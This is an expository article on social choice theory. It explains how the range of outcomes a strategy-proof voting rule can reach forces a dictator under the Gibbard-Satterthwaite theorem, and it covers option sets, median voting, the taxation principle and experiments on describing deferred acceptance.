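# The range of a strategy-proof social choice rule: how the outcomes a rule can reach limit what it can be

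## What are a rule's range and strategy-proofness?

A social choice rule is a procedure that turns the preferences people report into one collective decision, such as who wins an election, where to build a fire station or how high to set a tax. Social choice theory, a field between economics, philosophy and political science, studies which properties such a rule can combine. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better outcome by reporting a false preference. Its range is the set of outcomes it can produce. If people may hold any preference and the range contains three or more outcomes, a strategy-proof rule must always let the same person decide. Most of the theory concerns why this is so and what changes when the preferences people may hold are more limited.

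### Preferences, profiles and rules

An *outcome* is one of the mutually exclusive things a group might end up with. The examples below have three outcomes, a, b and c, and three voters, numbered 1 to 3. A voter has a *strict preference* for a over b if she thinks a is better, and a *weak preference* if she thinks a is at least as good, so she may be indifferent. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, counts thirteen ways to rank three outcomes when ties are allowed. Six have no ties: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc means "a best, then b, then c". The examples use only these six.

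A *profile* is a list of preferences, one for each voter. In the profile (abc, bca, cab), voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first and voter 3 ranks c first. Each of the three voters has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. The *domain* is the set of profiles for which the rule must choose an outcome, and it usually depends on which preferences each voter may report. If voters may report any ranking, the domain contains all 216 profiles. If nobody may rank b last, each voter has four possible rankings and the domain contains 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles.

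A *rule* is a function f from the domain to the set of outcomes, so it assigns one outcome to every profile. With so few voters, it can be written out as a table. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* does this for a version of plurality voting with a as the default. The rule selects b if at least two voters rank b first, c if at least two rank c first, and a in every other case. At (abc, bca, cab), each voter ranks a different outcome first, so the outcome is a. A rule does not have to be sensible. There are 3 to the power 216 ways to fill in the table, a number with 104 digits, and most of them follow no sensible pattern.

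### The range

The *range* of a rule is the set of outcomes that it selects for at least one profile in its domain. Bonanno's rule has range {a, b, c}, since each outcome wins at some profile. If the returning officer counted every first place for c as a first place for a, the voters would still rank c on their ballots, but the range would be {a, b}.

Suppose there are ten candidates for a post, an odd number of voters, and every voter ranks all ten candidates. One rule appoints the first candidate on the list regardless of the ballots. A second depends only on whether each voter ranks the first candidate on the list above the second, and appoints whichever of those two the majority prefers. A third appoints the candidate with the most first places. All three rules use the same candidates and ballots, but their ranges have one, two and ten members, respectively.

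In these examples, the incentive to lie depends on the rule's range. Under the constant rule, no report changes the outcome, so no one gains by lying. Under the two-candidate majority vote, only a voter's preference between those two candidates counts, and lying about it gives a vote to the one the voter likes less. Only the third rule gives anyone a reason to lie. A theorem about all rules "for three or more candidates" would therefore have the first two rules as counterexamples, and the number of candidates on the ballot would not explain why.

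### Strategy-proofness

A voter *manipulates* a rule if, with everyone else's reports unchanged, a false report gets her an outcome that she strictly prefers, by her true preference, to the one she would get by reporting truthfully. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word as a technical term for strategic misreporting, with no blame implied. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can manipulate it at any profile in the domain. Let Rᵢ be voter i's true preference, R′ᵢ any other report, and R₋ᵢ the reports of the other voters. Then f is strategy-proof if voter i always weakly prefers, according to Rᵢ, the outcome f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) to the outcome f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

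Plurality voting is not strategy-proof, as an example with five voters shows. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Two voters have voted for b and two for c. The fifth ranks a first, c second and b last.

| Fifth voter votes for | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | 1 | 2 | 2 | b, on the tie-break |
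| b | 0 | 3 | 2 | b |
| c | 0 | 2 | 3 | c |

If she votes honestly, the outcome is b, which she likes least. If she lies and votes for c, the outcome is c, her second choice. She cannot get her favourite with any vote, because the other four ballots leave her only b and c to choose between (called her *option set* in the next section).

The three-voter rule with the default has the same weakness. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is bca while voter 2 reports cba and voter 3 reports abc. If voter 1 is honest, all three first choices differ and the default a wins, which is her worst outcome. If she reports cab instead, c has two first places and wins.

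A rule is not strategy-proof if even one voter can gain by lying at even one profile, whether or not the other voters ever can. Bonanno gives an example of a rule that fails in this way, in which voter 1's first choice gets 1.5 points and the first choices of voters 2 and 3 get one point each. Voter 1 can never gain by lying, because if the other two agree on a first choice, it wins whatever she reports, and if they disagree, her own first choice wins when she reports it. But suppose voter 1 reports cba, voter 3 reports abc, and voter 2's true ranking is bac. If voter 2 reports truthfully, c wins with 1.5 points to one each for a and b, which is voter 2's worst outcome. If voter 2 puts a first instead, a wins with two points.

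Another reason the range matters more than the list of names is that a strategy-proof rule must ignore how voters rank outcomes it never selects. Suppose two profiles differ only in where voters place these unreachable outcomes, so each voter ranks the members of the range in the same order in both. We can turn the first profile into the second by changing one voter's report at a time. Suppose the outcome switches from x to y at some step. Both x and y are in the range, so the voter whose report changed ranks them the same way before and after. If she prefers y, she could gain at the earlier profile by submitting the later report. If she prefers x, she could gain at the later profile by submitting the earlier one. Strategy-proofness excludes both cases, so the outcome never switches.

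The argument is standard when the domain contains every profile. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, needed a much harder argument to reach the same conclusion on a smaller domain, where changing one report at a time can lead to profiles outside it. In the ten-candidate election, a strategy-proof rule with three possible winners is therefore a three-candidate rule, because voters' opinions of the other seven candidates do not affect who wins.

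### Dictators and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A *dictator* is a voter whose best outcome within the range is the rule's outcome at every profile. If a rule always selects voter 1's first choice from a, b and c, she is a dictator. She is also a dictator if the rule always selects whichever of a and b she prefers. When she reports cba, this second rule selects b, which is her favourite in the range but not her favourite overall. Voter 1 with her 1.5 points is privileged but not a dictator, because the other two voters overrule her whenever they agree on something else. If the definition allows ties, the dictator gets one of her joint favourites in the range.

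The central result of the subject is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, whose proof comes later. Suppose that voters may report any strict ranking of a finite set of outcomes, and that the rule's range contains at least three outcomes. If the rule is strategy-proof, then it has a dictator on its range. Conversely, any rule with a dictator on its range is strategy-proof, because the dictator gets their favorite outcome in the range by reporting honestly and nobody else's report has any effect.

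Textbooks often state the theorem differently. Bonanno assumes that there are at least three alternatives and that the rule respects unanimity, meaning that it selects x whenever everyone ranks x first. Together, these assumptions imply a range of at least three outcomes. Salles instead assumes, for simplicity, that every alternative can win, and remarks that a rule without this property is hard to interpret in a voting context. That seems right for elections, since it would be odd to list a candidate who cannot win. It is less odd in other settings, and sometimes strategy-proofness forces an outcome out of the range, whatever the designer wanted. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that replacing "every alternative can win" with "the range has at least three outcomes" gives a slightly stronger theorem. The stronger version also covers a rule under which only four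 of ten candidates can ever win.

The case of three voters and three outcomes shows how much the theorem excludes. Of all the ways to fill in the table, exactly sixty are strategy-proof. Three are the constant rules. Fifty-four have a two-outcome range, eighteen for each pair of outcomes, and include majority voting (a later section describes this family). The last three have the full range, and each always chooses the favorite outcome of one particular voter.

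The result began as an aside in Dummett and Farquharson's *Stability in voting* (1961), which is mainly about when majority voting settles on a stable outcome. As Salles recounts, they called it unlikely that any voting procedure exists in which "it can never be advantageous for any voter" to vote insincerely. Taken literally, the conjecture is false, because constant rules, two-outcome majority votes and dictatorships are all procedures of that kind. Adding the range condition and the clause about dictators turns it into a theorem.

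Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for all "significant" voting systems in which chance plays no part, using a more general result about game forms. A *game form* is a game with no utilities attached to its outcomes. Each player picks an action, and the actions together determine the outcome. The actions need not be rankings, so a ballot on which voters give grades or tick several names also counts. A player has a dominant strategy if one of her actions is best for her, given her own utilities, whatever the others do. Her dominant strategy may change when her utilities change. Gibbard showed that only trivial game forms guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' utilities are, so replacing ranked ballots with another kind does not avoid the problem.

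Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, reached the voting result independently in his 1973 doctoral thesis. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, reports that his better-known 1975 journal article came after he had read Gibbard's proof. The article uses separate notation for the set of alternatives and the range. It also distinguishes a full dictator, who chooses among all the alternatives, from a partial dictator, who chooses only among those in a smaller range.

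The theorem still shapes current research. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) gives another impossibility result for rules that produce a complete ranking of the candidates instead of a single winner, provided the rules treat voters alike and respect unanimity.

### Which rules for a range, which ranges for a domain

One question is which strategy-proof rules have a given range. When voters may have any strict ranking and the range contains at least three outcomes, the theorem shows that the only such rules are dictatorships, one for each voter. Smaller ranges can allow rules that are not dictatorships.

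In the other line of work, the domain is fixed and the question is which sets of outcomes can be the range of a strategy-proof rule. If every ranking is admissible, any non-empty set can be, since the rule can let voter 1 choose from it. A smaller domain can rule some sets out. Suppose everyone agrees that b is the worst outcome, so that the only admissible rankings are acb and cab, and suppose a strategy-proof rule selects b at one of the eight profiles. If any one voter then changes her report, the outcome must still be b, because she would prefer any other outcome and so would have had a reason to lie. Repeating this argument one voter at a time shows that the rule selects b at all eight profiles. A strategy-proof rule on this domain therefore selects b either always or never, so its range cannot be {a, b, c}.

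The two inquiries also interact. Campbell and Kelly consider only profiles in which, for every pair of outcomes, at least two voters disagree about which is better. With three voters and three outcomes, that is 102 of the 216 profiles. They prove that a strategy-proof rule on this domain with at least three outcomes in its range has a dictator. Their proof reduces the number of voters by looking at profiles where two voters report the same ranking. This step would fail if the rule could not reach every outcome in its range on those profiles, so they prove in a separate paper, *Two Theorems on the Range of Strategy-proof Rules on a Restricted Domain* (2014), that it can.

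Adding profiles to such a domain can make room for a strategy-proof rule with full range and no dictator, even though each new profile is a new opportunity to manipulate. Campbell and Kelly show this for three outcomes and an odd number of voters by adding the profiles in which every voter ranks c first. Their rule selects c at those profiles and the majority winner between a and b at all the others. No voter wants to manipulate at an added profile, because everyone already has her favourite. At an original profile, a voter could bring about c only if all the others ranked c first. She must then rank c last herself, since otherwise everyone would prefer c to a or everyone would prefer c to b, so the lie would produce her worst outcome. On the original profiles the rule's range is only a and b, so the theorem for that domain does not apply to it.

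## What can one voter reach once the others have reported?

In the five-voter plurality example, the fifth voter could choose only between b and c once the other four had voted. The set {b, c} is her *option set*, the outcomes she can still reach once everyone else has reported. Voter i's option set, usually written Oᵢ(R₋ᵢ), contains each outcome x for which some admissible report R′ᵢ gives f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = x.

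Conversely, once voter i has reported Rᵢ, the other voters can jointly reach a set of outcomes O₋ᵢ(Rᵢ). In the plurality example, the other four voters can elect any of the three candidates however the fifth votes. More generally, fixing the reports of any group leaves a rule for the remaining voters, called a *reduced rule*, whose range is the option set of those voters. If the original rule is strategy-proof, so is every reduced rule, because anyone who could manipulate the reduced rule could manipulate the original in the same way. Any theorem about the range of a strategy-proof rule therefore also applies to its option sets.

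Option sets vary widely between rules. A dictator who may rank any outcome first always has the whole range as her option set, and every other voter's option set contains only one outcome. When an odd number of voters choose between two candidates by majority, a voter can reach both candidates if the others are tied and only one otherwise.

### Strategy-proofness as a choice from a set

A rule is strategy-proof exactly when, at every profile, it gives every voter a best outcome from her option set. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) credits this equivalence to a 1979 article by the economist Peter Hammond.

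Suppose first that the rule is strategy-proof, and take any outcome x in voter i's option set. Some report R′ᵢ produces x. If voter i preferred x to the outcome of her honest report, she would gain by submitting R′ᵢ instead, which strategy-proofness rules out. So the outcome of her honest report is at least as good for her as every outcome in the set.

Now suppose that every voter always gets a best outcome from her option set. Voter i's option set depends only on R₋ᵢ, so she cannot change it by reporting falsely. She can only move the outcome to another member of the same set, which she cannot prefer because she already has a best one.

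This nearly restates the definition, but it separates two things that the definition combines. One is the set of outcomes a voter can reach, which the others' reports determine, and the other is whether the rule picks her favourite from that set. Bonanno's three-voter rule with the default a fails on the second. In the earlier example, voter 1's option set is {a, c}, and the rule gives her a although she prefers c.

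If a voter has several joint favourites in her option set, the equivalence allows the rule to select any of them. The choice may matter a great deal to another voter, so a full description of the rule must include how it breaks such ties.

### Four facts about the range

Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, collects four facts about strategy-proof rules from his earlier work with Michel Le Breton. The facts hold with almost no assumptions about what the outcomes are. He assumes that all voters choose their reports from the same set of preferences and that any combination of these reports is an admissible profile.

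1. Every admissible preference has a best outcome on the range.
2. If one outcome in the range is every voter's unique top on the range, the rule selects it.
3. If the reports of some voters are fixed and all the remaining voters have the same unique top on their option set, the rule selects that outcome.
4. If a group of voters share a unique top on the range, that outcome stays in the option set they leave to the rest.

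Fact 1 is trivial with finitely many outcomes, since any ranking of a finite set has a best member, but it needs a proof with infinitely many. For any admissible preference R and any outcome y in the range, some profile produces y. Suppose the voters at that profile switch their reports to R one at a time. Each new outcome is at least as good under R as the one before, because strategy-proofness means that a voter whose true preference is R cannot gain by reporting anything else. Once everyone reports R, the outcome is therefore at least as good as y. This final outcome is the same for every choice of y, so it is a best outcome in the range under R.

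Suppose, for example, that the outcomes are amounts of money to spend on a park, and voters may report that they always want more. No strategy-proof rule can then have as its range all the amounts below 10 but not 10 itself, since a voter who wants more would have no best amount. (The section on divisible goods takes up the closed and bounded ranges that this kind of argument produces.)

One argument proves both fact 2 and fact 4. Let x be the unique top on the range for every member of some group. Since x is in the range, some profile produces it. Starting from that profile, replace the group members' reports with their true preferences, one member at a time, leaving all other reports unchanged. Each member could have had x by keeping her old report, and she likes nothing else in the range as much, so by strategy-proofness the outcome is still x after each change. When the whole group reports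 truthfully, the others' reports still produce x, so x is in their option set, which is fact 4. If the group contains every voter, the true profile produces x, which is fact 2.

Fact 3 is fact 2 applied to a reduced rule.

Only fact 1 needs the assumption that all voters have the same admissible preferences. Suppose voter 2 dictates an amount strictly between 0 and 10 and may report only preferences whose best amount lies in that interval. Voter 1 always wants more. The rule is strategy-proof, yet voter 1's preference has no best outcome on the range, because the range has no largest amount. If voter 2 could also hold that preference, the rule would have no best amount to select for her.

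The word "unique" also matters because a strategy-proof rule can select either a or b when every voter is indifferent between them and prefers both to everything else in the range. All four facts concern a voter's top on the range, which may differ from the voter's overall favourite.

### The median of three peaks

Suppose three voters must choose a point between 0 and 10, such as the location of a fire station along a road. Each voter has a *single-peaked* preference, meaning that she has one best point, her peak, and likes points less the further they are from it in either direction. The voters report their peaks, and the rule selects the middle one.

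Suppose the rule selects the median of three reported peaks, and the other two voters have reported 3 and 7. If voter 1 reports 3 or less, the outcome is 3. If she reports 7 or more, it is 7. If she reports something in between, the outcome is her own report. Her option set is therefore the interval from 3 to 7. Her best point in this interval is her peak if the interval contains it, and the nearer end otherwise. The median rule selects this point when she reports her true peak. For example, if her peak is at 9, she gets 7, and she would still get 7 if she reported 10.

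The average of the three reports fails the same test. With the others at 3 and 7, voter 1 can reach any point from 3⅓ to 6⅔. If her peak is 6 and she reports it truthfully, the average is 5⅓. The point 6 is in her option set, but she can get it only by misreporting her peak as 8.

Under the median rule, if voter 2 changes her report from 3 to 5 while voter 3 stays at 7, voter 1's option set shrinks to the interval from 5 to 7. The outcome stays at 7 if voter 1's peak is 9, but moves from 4 to 5 if the peak is 4, because 4 is no longer reachable.

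So voters can change one another's option sets, but under the median rule they cannot gain by misreporting to do so. Suppose voter 2's true peak is 3 and voter 1's is 4. If voter 2 reports 5 instead of 3, the outcome moves from 4 to 5, further from her own peak. If she reports 0, voter 1's option set widens to the interval from 0 to 7, but the outcome stays at 4 because that is voter 1's peak.

Two voters together have a larger option set than one voter alone. Whatever voter 1 reports, the other two can reach any point from 0 to 10 by both naming it. It therefore takes two reports to narrow the set of reachable outcomes, and the third voter then chooses from the outcomes that remain.

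### One outcome for several option sets

When the three peaks are 3, 5 and 7, each voter faces a different option set, and the outcome has to be the best point in all of them:

| Voter's peak | The other two peaks | Option set | Best point in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 and 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 to 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 |

A rule can easily give one voter no reason to lie by using the others' reports to determine a set of outcomes and letting her choose from it. Strategy-proof rules are hard to find because the rule selects only one outcome, and that outcome must be every voter's best choice from her own set, as in the last column.

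One natural attempt at a strategy-proof rule for two voters and the outcomes a, b and c lets voter 1 strike out the outcome she ranks last and then gives voter 2 his favourite of the remaining two. Voter 2 never has a reason to lie, but voter 1 sometimes does. Suppose her true ranking is abc and voter 2 reports bac. If she reports truthfully, she strikes out c and voter 2 gets b. If she reports acb instead, she strikes out b and voter 2 gets a, which she prefers. Her option set given voter 2's report is {a, b}, and reporting truthfully gets her the outcome in it that she likes less.

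We could try to repair the rule by selecting a at the profile (abc, bac). Voter 1 then gets his top choice, but voter 2 can gain by reporting bca instead, because the rule still selects b there and he prefers b to a. So the rule now selects voter 1's best reachable outcome at this profile, but no longer voter 2's. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any series of such repairs that makes the rule strategy-proof and keeps all three outcomes reachable must make one of the two voters a dictator.

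Proofs in this subject often use profiles built to expose a conflict of this kind. Weymark gives one voter a preference R and all the others the same preference S. If S has a unique top on the option set that the first voter leaves the others, that top is the outcome by fact 3. It must also be the first voter's best outcome in the option set the others leave her. Weymark then changes S while keeping its top fixed to show which option sets are possible. With single-peaked preferences and an interval as the range, every option set must also be an interval, as in the median example. With all continuous preferences that have a unique top on the range, every option set must be either the whole range or a single outcome, which leads to a dictator in the next section.

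### Origins and the taxation principle

Weymark attributes the option-set method to three works: Laffond (1980); Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein (1981), on mechanisms for allocating goods; and Salvador Barberà (1983), which gave a direct proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. He credits most of the later revival of interest in strategy-proof rules to Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990). It proves that every non-dictatorial rule with more than two outcomes in its range is manipulable when voters may report any continuous preference, meaning roughly one that ranks nearby outcomes close together. With finitely many outcomes this is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but with infinitely many, neither theorem implies the other, because voters restricted to continuous preferences have fewer false preferences they can report.

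Hammond's *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979) is older than all of these and came from a different field. Economists know its main result as the *taxation principle*. Suppose a government cannot observe how productive people are, so it asks them and assigns each person an amount to earn and an amount to keep, depending on the answer. People who report low productivity earn 20,000 and keep 24,000, those in the middle earn 50,000 and keep 44,000, and those at the top earn 90,000 and keep 68,000. If nobody gains by lying, the government can instead publish the three combinations as a tax schedule, forbid all others, and let people choose. Everyone picks the combination she would have received by answering truthfully, because the schedule is her option set.

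Hammond's result got the name "taxation principle" only later. Renes and Zoutman (2014), in *When a Price is Enough*, trace the name to applications of the result to taxation, including work by Rochet in 1985 and Guesnerie in 1995. The phrase appears in the title of Rochet's article, *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations*. Guesnerie, in *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Taxation*, treats tax systems as devices for extracting information.

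The principle guarantees that some tax system works, though possibly not one that a government would want. Renes and Zoutman point out that the guaranteed system works by forbidding any combination of choices that the government's plan assigns to nobody. In a market, people choose their earnings, savings and purchases separately, so they can form combinations that the government never meant to offer. Someone might pair the savings intended for high earners with the earnings intended for low earners. An ordinary schedule of tax rates may leave such combinations open, and some people may prefer them. The problem disappears, for example, when the plan already assigns every combination available in the market to somebody, because the range of the plan is then everything people could choose.

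### Describing a rule by its menu

Computer scientists and some economists call the option set a *menu*, and researchers have recently used menus to explain rules to participants. Strategy-proofness does little to help participants who do not know about it. In experiments and in real school and hospital admissions, many misreport their preferences even though they cannot gain by doing so.

Gonczarowski and colleagues propose describing a rule to each participant in two steps. First, the other participants' reports alone determine her menu. Then she receives the item on it that she ranked highest. For example, the median of three votes is usually described as a rule where the middle vote wins. In the menu description, a voter's menu consists of the other two votes and everything between them, and the item closest to her own vote wins. Anyone who understands this description can see that her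 vote does not affect the menu and that an honest vote gets her the best item on it.

An experiment tested the two descriptions of median voting on 100 people each. With the menu description, 80% of play was honest, against 70% with the usual one (p = 0.01). People who understood the description better were also more likely to play honestly with the menu description, but not with the usual one. In a sealed-bid auction with five bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the menu description made no difference.

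Every strategy-proof rule has a menu description, since one can always find the menu by trying all of a participant's possible reports. But this explains the rule poorly, so the difficulty is finding a simple description. The hardest case considered is *deferred acceptance*, which many places use to match students to schools and doctors to hospitals. Applicants propose to their favourite institution. Each institution provisionally keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then propose to the next institution on their list, until nobody has a proposal left to make. The procedure is strategy-proof for the applicants, but the usual proof is technical.

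In their menu description, the institutions propose instead, to every applicant except applicant 1. Applicant 1's menu consists of every institution that ranks her above the applicant it ends up with, and she gets her favourite of these.

A small example shows why it matters which side proposes. There are three applicants and two hospitals, h and k, with one place each. Applicant 2 prefers h and applicant 3 prefers k. Hospital h ranks the applicants 3, 1, 2 and hospital k ranks them 2, 1, 3. If applicants 2 and 3 propose first, each gets their favourite. If applicant 1 then proposes to h, h drops applicant 2, who proposes to k. Hospital k drops applicant 3, who proposes to h, and h drops applicant 1. Proposing to k sets off a similar chain, so her menu is empty. Yet before she proposed, both hospitals preferred her to the applicant they held, so that comparison would wrongly put both on her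 menu. When the hospitals propose instead, h gets applicant 3 and k gets applicant 2. Neither would swap for applicant 1, so the same comparison immediately gives the correct menu.

A drawback of the menu description is that it hides the fact that no place goes to two people, which is plain in the usual description. In the menu version, each applicant picks from her own list, and it takes a proof to show that no two pick the same place. If the applicants rather than the institutions proposed in the first step, nobody could gain by lying, but several applicants might receive the same place.

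In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 542 people, some recruited online and some at Cornell University. Each person received one of five descriptions of deferred acceptance and then played ten rounds of it, competing with three computerised participants for four prizes worth different amounts of money. They then answered eighteen questions testing whether they understood strategy-proofness.

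| Description | Average score on the test | Rounds with an honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A menu exists; no details of how to calculate it | 71% | 59% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Full menu description of deferred acceptance | 58% | 50% |
| Usual description of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |

Knowing how the procedure worked did little to help people see that it was strategy-proof. Of those who received the usual description, 76% calculated the outcome of a new case without a mistake on their first attempt, yet the group scored only two points higher on the test than people who had learned almost nothing. People who received the full menu description scored hardly any better, although strategy-proofness follows from it in one sentence. People did best when told only that others' reports determine a menu and that you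 get your favourite from it. This statement also worked better than the mathematically equivalent textbook definition.

The effect on behaviour was much weaker. The bare menu description produced honest rankings only three percentage points more often than the usual description, and each figure has a standard error of about three points. Honest ranking was more closely related to individual scores. Among people who scored below about 75%, roughly half of the rankings were honest, whatever the exact score. Above about 80%, most people ranked honestly in 80 to 100% of rounds. The experiment randomly assigned descriptions but not understanding, so other differences between those who grasped the idea and those who did not may explain part of this jump.

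## Why do three reachable outcomes force a dictator?

After one voter reports, the others can still reach some set of outcomes, and strategy-proofness tightly restricts what that set can be. If voters may report any strict ranking and the range contains at least three outcomes, then the voter's report either always determines the outcome or never affects it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows. Barberà and Peleg introduced the argument below, and Weymark organized its first half into steps that also work for other kinds of preferences.

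### The proof for two voters

Let f be a strategy-proof rule for two voters with at least three outcomes in its range. Such a rule does not depend on how voters rank outcomes it never selects, so we can leave those outcomes out of the rankings.

When voter 1 reports R₁, he leaves voter 2 an option set, which we call O(R₁). We already know that voter 2 always gets his favourite outcome in O(R₁), and that O(R₁) always contains voter 1's top (fact 4 in the previous section).

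Step 1 is to show that O(R₁) depends only on voter 1's top. Let R₁ and R′₁ be two rankings with the same top x, and suppose voter 2 can reach some outcome y after R₁ but not after R′₁. Since x is in both option sets, y is not x. Now let voter 2 rank y first and x second. He gets y after R₁, but after R′₁ he cannot get y, so he gets x. If R₁ is voter 1's true ranking, reporting it gets her y, while reporting R′₁ gets her x, her favourite. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so there is no such y. We can therefore write O(x) for the option set that voter 1 leaves whenever she puts x on top. By the same argument with the voters exchanged, the option set that voter 2 leaves voter 1 depends only on his top.

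Step 2 shows that O(x) is either {x} or the whole range. Suppose it is neither. Then it contains some outcome w other than x and lacks some outcome v in the range. Let voter 1 rank x first. If voter 2 ranks v first and w second, he gets w. If he ranks v first and x second, he gets x. His top is v in both cases, so by step 1 he leaves voter 1 the same option set in both. That set contains x, because his second ranking leads to x. Since x is voter 1's favourite, the outcome should also be x when he ranks w second, but it is w.

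After step 2, each of voter 1's possible tops either settles the outcome or leaves voter 2 a free choice. Step 3 is to show that all her tops have the same effect. Suppose O(x) is {x} but O(y) is the whole range. Take a third outcome z in the range. Let voter 1 rank y first and x second, and let voter 2 rank z first. If voter 1 is honest, voter 2 can reach any outcome in the range and gets z. If voter 1 instead reports a ranking with x on top, the outcome is x, which she prefers to z, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

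Step 4 is to identify the dictator. If every top of voter 1 leaves voter 2 only that outcome, the outcome is always voter 1's top, so she is the dictator. If every top of voter 1 leaves voter 2 the whole range, voter 2 always gets his top, so he is the dictator.

### The steps on three outcomes

With outcomes a, b and c, two voters have 36 possible profiles, so there are 3^36 rules, about 150 quadrillion. Most of them do not satisfy the two facts that the proof starts from. Any rule that satisfies both is fully described by the option sets that voter 1's six rankings leave voter 2. After the ranking abc, for example, the option set must contain a, so it is {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} or {a, b, c}.

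| Conditions so far | What remains free | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| The two starting facts | Four option sets for each of six rankings | 4⁶ = 4,096 |
| Step 1 | Four option sets for each of three tops | 4³ = 64 |
| Step 2 | Two option sets for each of three tops | 2³ = 8 |
| Step 3 | One choice for all tops together | 2 |

The rule from the previous section in which voter 1 strikes out her last-ranked outcome is one of the 4,096. Her reports abc and acb both rank a first, but abc leaves {a, b} and acb leaves {a, c}. We can exploit this difference as in Step 1. Since b is reachable after abc but not after acb, let voter 2 rank b first and a second. This gives the profile (abc, bac), where we found the manipulation before.

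Under one of the 64 rules, voter 1 proposes her top outcome and voter 2 either accepts it or insists on a default, a. Voter 2's option sets are {a}, {a, b} and {a, c} when voter 1 proposes a, b and c respectively, and step 2 excludes the last two. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is bca and voter 2 reports cab. If she proposes b, he insists on a, her worst outcome. She does better by proposing c, her second choice, because he accepts it.

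One of the last eight rules selects a if voter 1 ranks it first and otherwise selects voter 2's favourite. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is bac and voter 2 ranks c first. If voter 1 reports honestly, she gets c, her worst outcome, but if she reports abc, she gets a. The only two rules under which no voter can gain by misreporting are the one in which voter 1 always chooses and the one in which voter 2 always chooses.

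### Where the third outcome is needed

With two voters, the rule "a unless both voters prefer b" satisfies the conclusions of steps 1 and 2. If voter 1 reports that she prefers a, she leaves voter 2 the option set {a}. If she reports that she prefers b, she leaves {a, b}, which is the whole range. Step 3 rules out this mix of a single-outcome option set and the whole range when the range has three or more outcomes.

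The manipulation in step 3 does not work when only two outcomes are reachable. Voter 1 prefers b, and when she says so, voter 2 can choose either a or b. If he chooses b, she has her favourite. If he chooses a, she could lie and say that she prefers a, but the outcome would still be a. Lying helps her only if he would otherwise choose something worse for her than what the lie secures, and that requires a third outcome.

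The rule "a unless both voters prefer b" is strategy-proof, and it has no dictator, since either voter can keep the outcome at a against the other's wishes. When the range is just a and b, a rule can respond to each of voter 1's two possible top choices by either selecting that outcome or letting voter 2 choose between both. This gives four possible rules, all strategy-proof. Two are dictatorships, and the other two are the rule above and its mirror image, "b unless both voters prefer a".

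The third outcome must be one the rule can select. If c is on the ballot but the rule compares only a and b, voter 2 can rank c first, as step 3 requires, but the outcome is still a or b.

### Merging two voters into one

Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, extends the result to any number of voters by treating two of them as one. Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 voters, where n is at least three, and let f be a strategy-proof rule for n voters with at least three outcomes in its range. Define a rule g for n − 1 voters by counting voter 1's report twice:

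g(R₁, R₃, …, Rₙ) = f(R₁, R₁, R₃, …, Rₙ).

To apply the theorem to g, we need g to still have at least three outcomes in its range and still be strategy-proof. If x is in the range of f, then f selects x when everybody ranks x first (fact 2), and that profile is also available under g. So g has the same range as f.

Voters 3 to n cannot manipulate g, because they could then manipulate f. For the merged voter, suppose her true ranking is R and she considers reporting R′. Let the two original voters make this change one after the other:

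- If both report R, the outcome is p.
- If voter 1 reports R′ and voter 2 reports R, the outcome is q.
- If both report R′, the outcome is r.

Since voter 1 cannot gain by lying in f, p is at least as good as q under R. Since voter 2 cannot gain either, q is at least as good as r under R. So p is at least as good as r, and the merged voter has no reason to lie.

So g has a dictator by assumption. Suppose first that it is one of the unmerged voters, j. Take any profile of f, let a be voter j's top, and let b be the outcome. If voter 2 switched to voter 1's ranking R₁, the two would report the same ranking and the outcome would be a, because j dictates g. The outcome would also be a if voter 1 instead switched to voter 2's ranking R₂. Since f is strategy-proof, voter 1 can't gain from that switch, so b is at least as good as a under R₁. At the profile where both report R₁, voter 2 could change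 the outcome from a to b by reporting R₂, so a is at least as good as b under R₁. The ranking is strict, so a and b are the same outcome, and voter j dictates f as well.

Now suppose that the merged voter dictates g. Fixing the reports of voters 3 to n gives a reduced rule for voters 1 and 2. This rule selects their common top whenever they report the same ranking, so its range is the whole range of f. By the two-voter theorem, one of these two voters dictates the reduced rule.

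We still have to show that the same one of voters 1 and 2 dictates whatever the others report. Suppose that voter 1 dictates for some reports of the others and voter 2 for different ones. If we change the others' reports from the first list to the second, one voter at a time, then at some step the dictator changes from voter 1 to voter 2 when a single voter j changes her report from Rⱼ to R′ⱼ. Pick two outcomes a and b such that a is better than b under Rⱼ, and let voter 1 rank b first and voter 2 rank a first. If j's true ranking is Rⱼ, she gets b by reporting it and a by reporting R′ⱼ. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the same voter always dictates.

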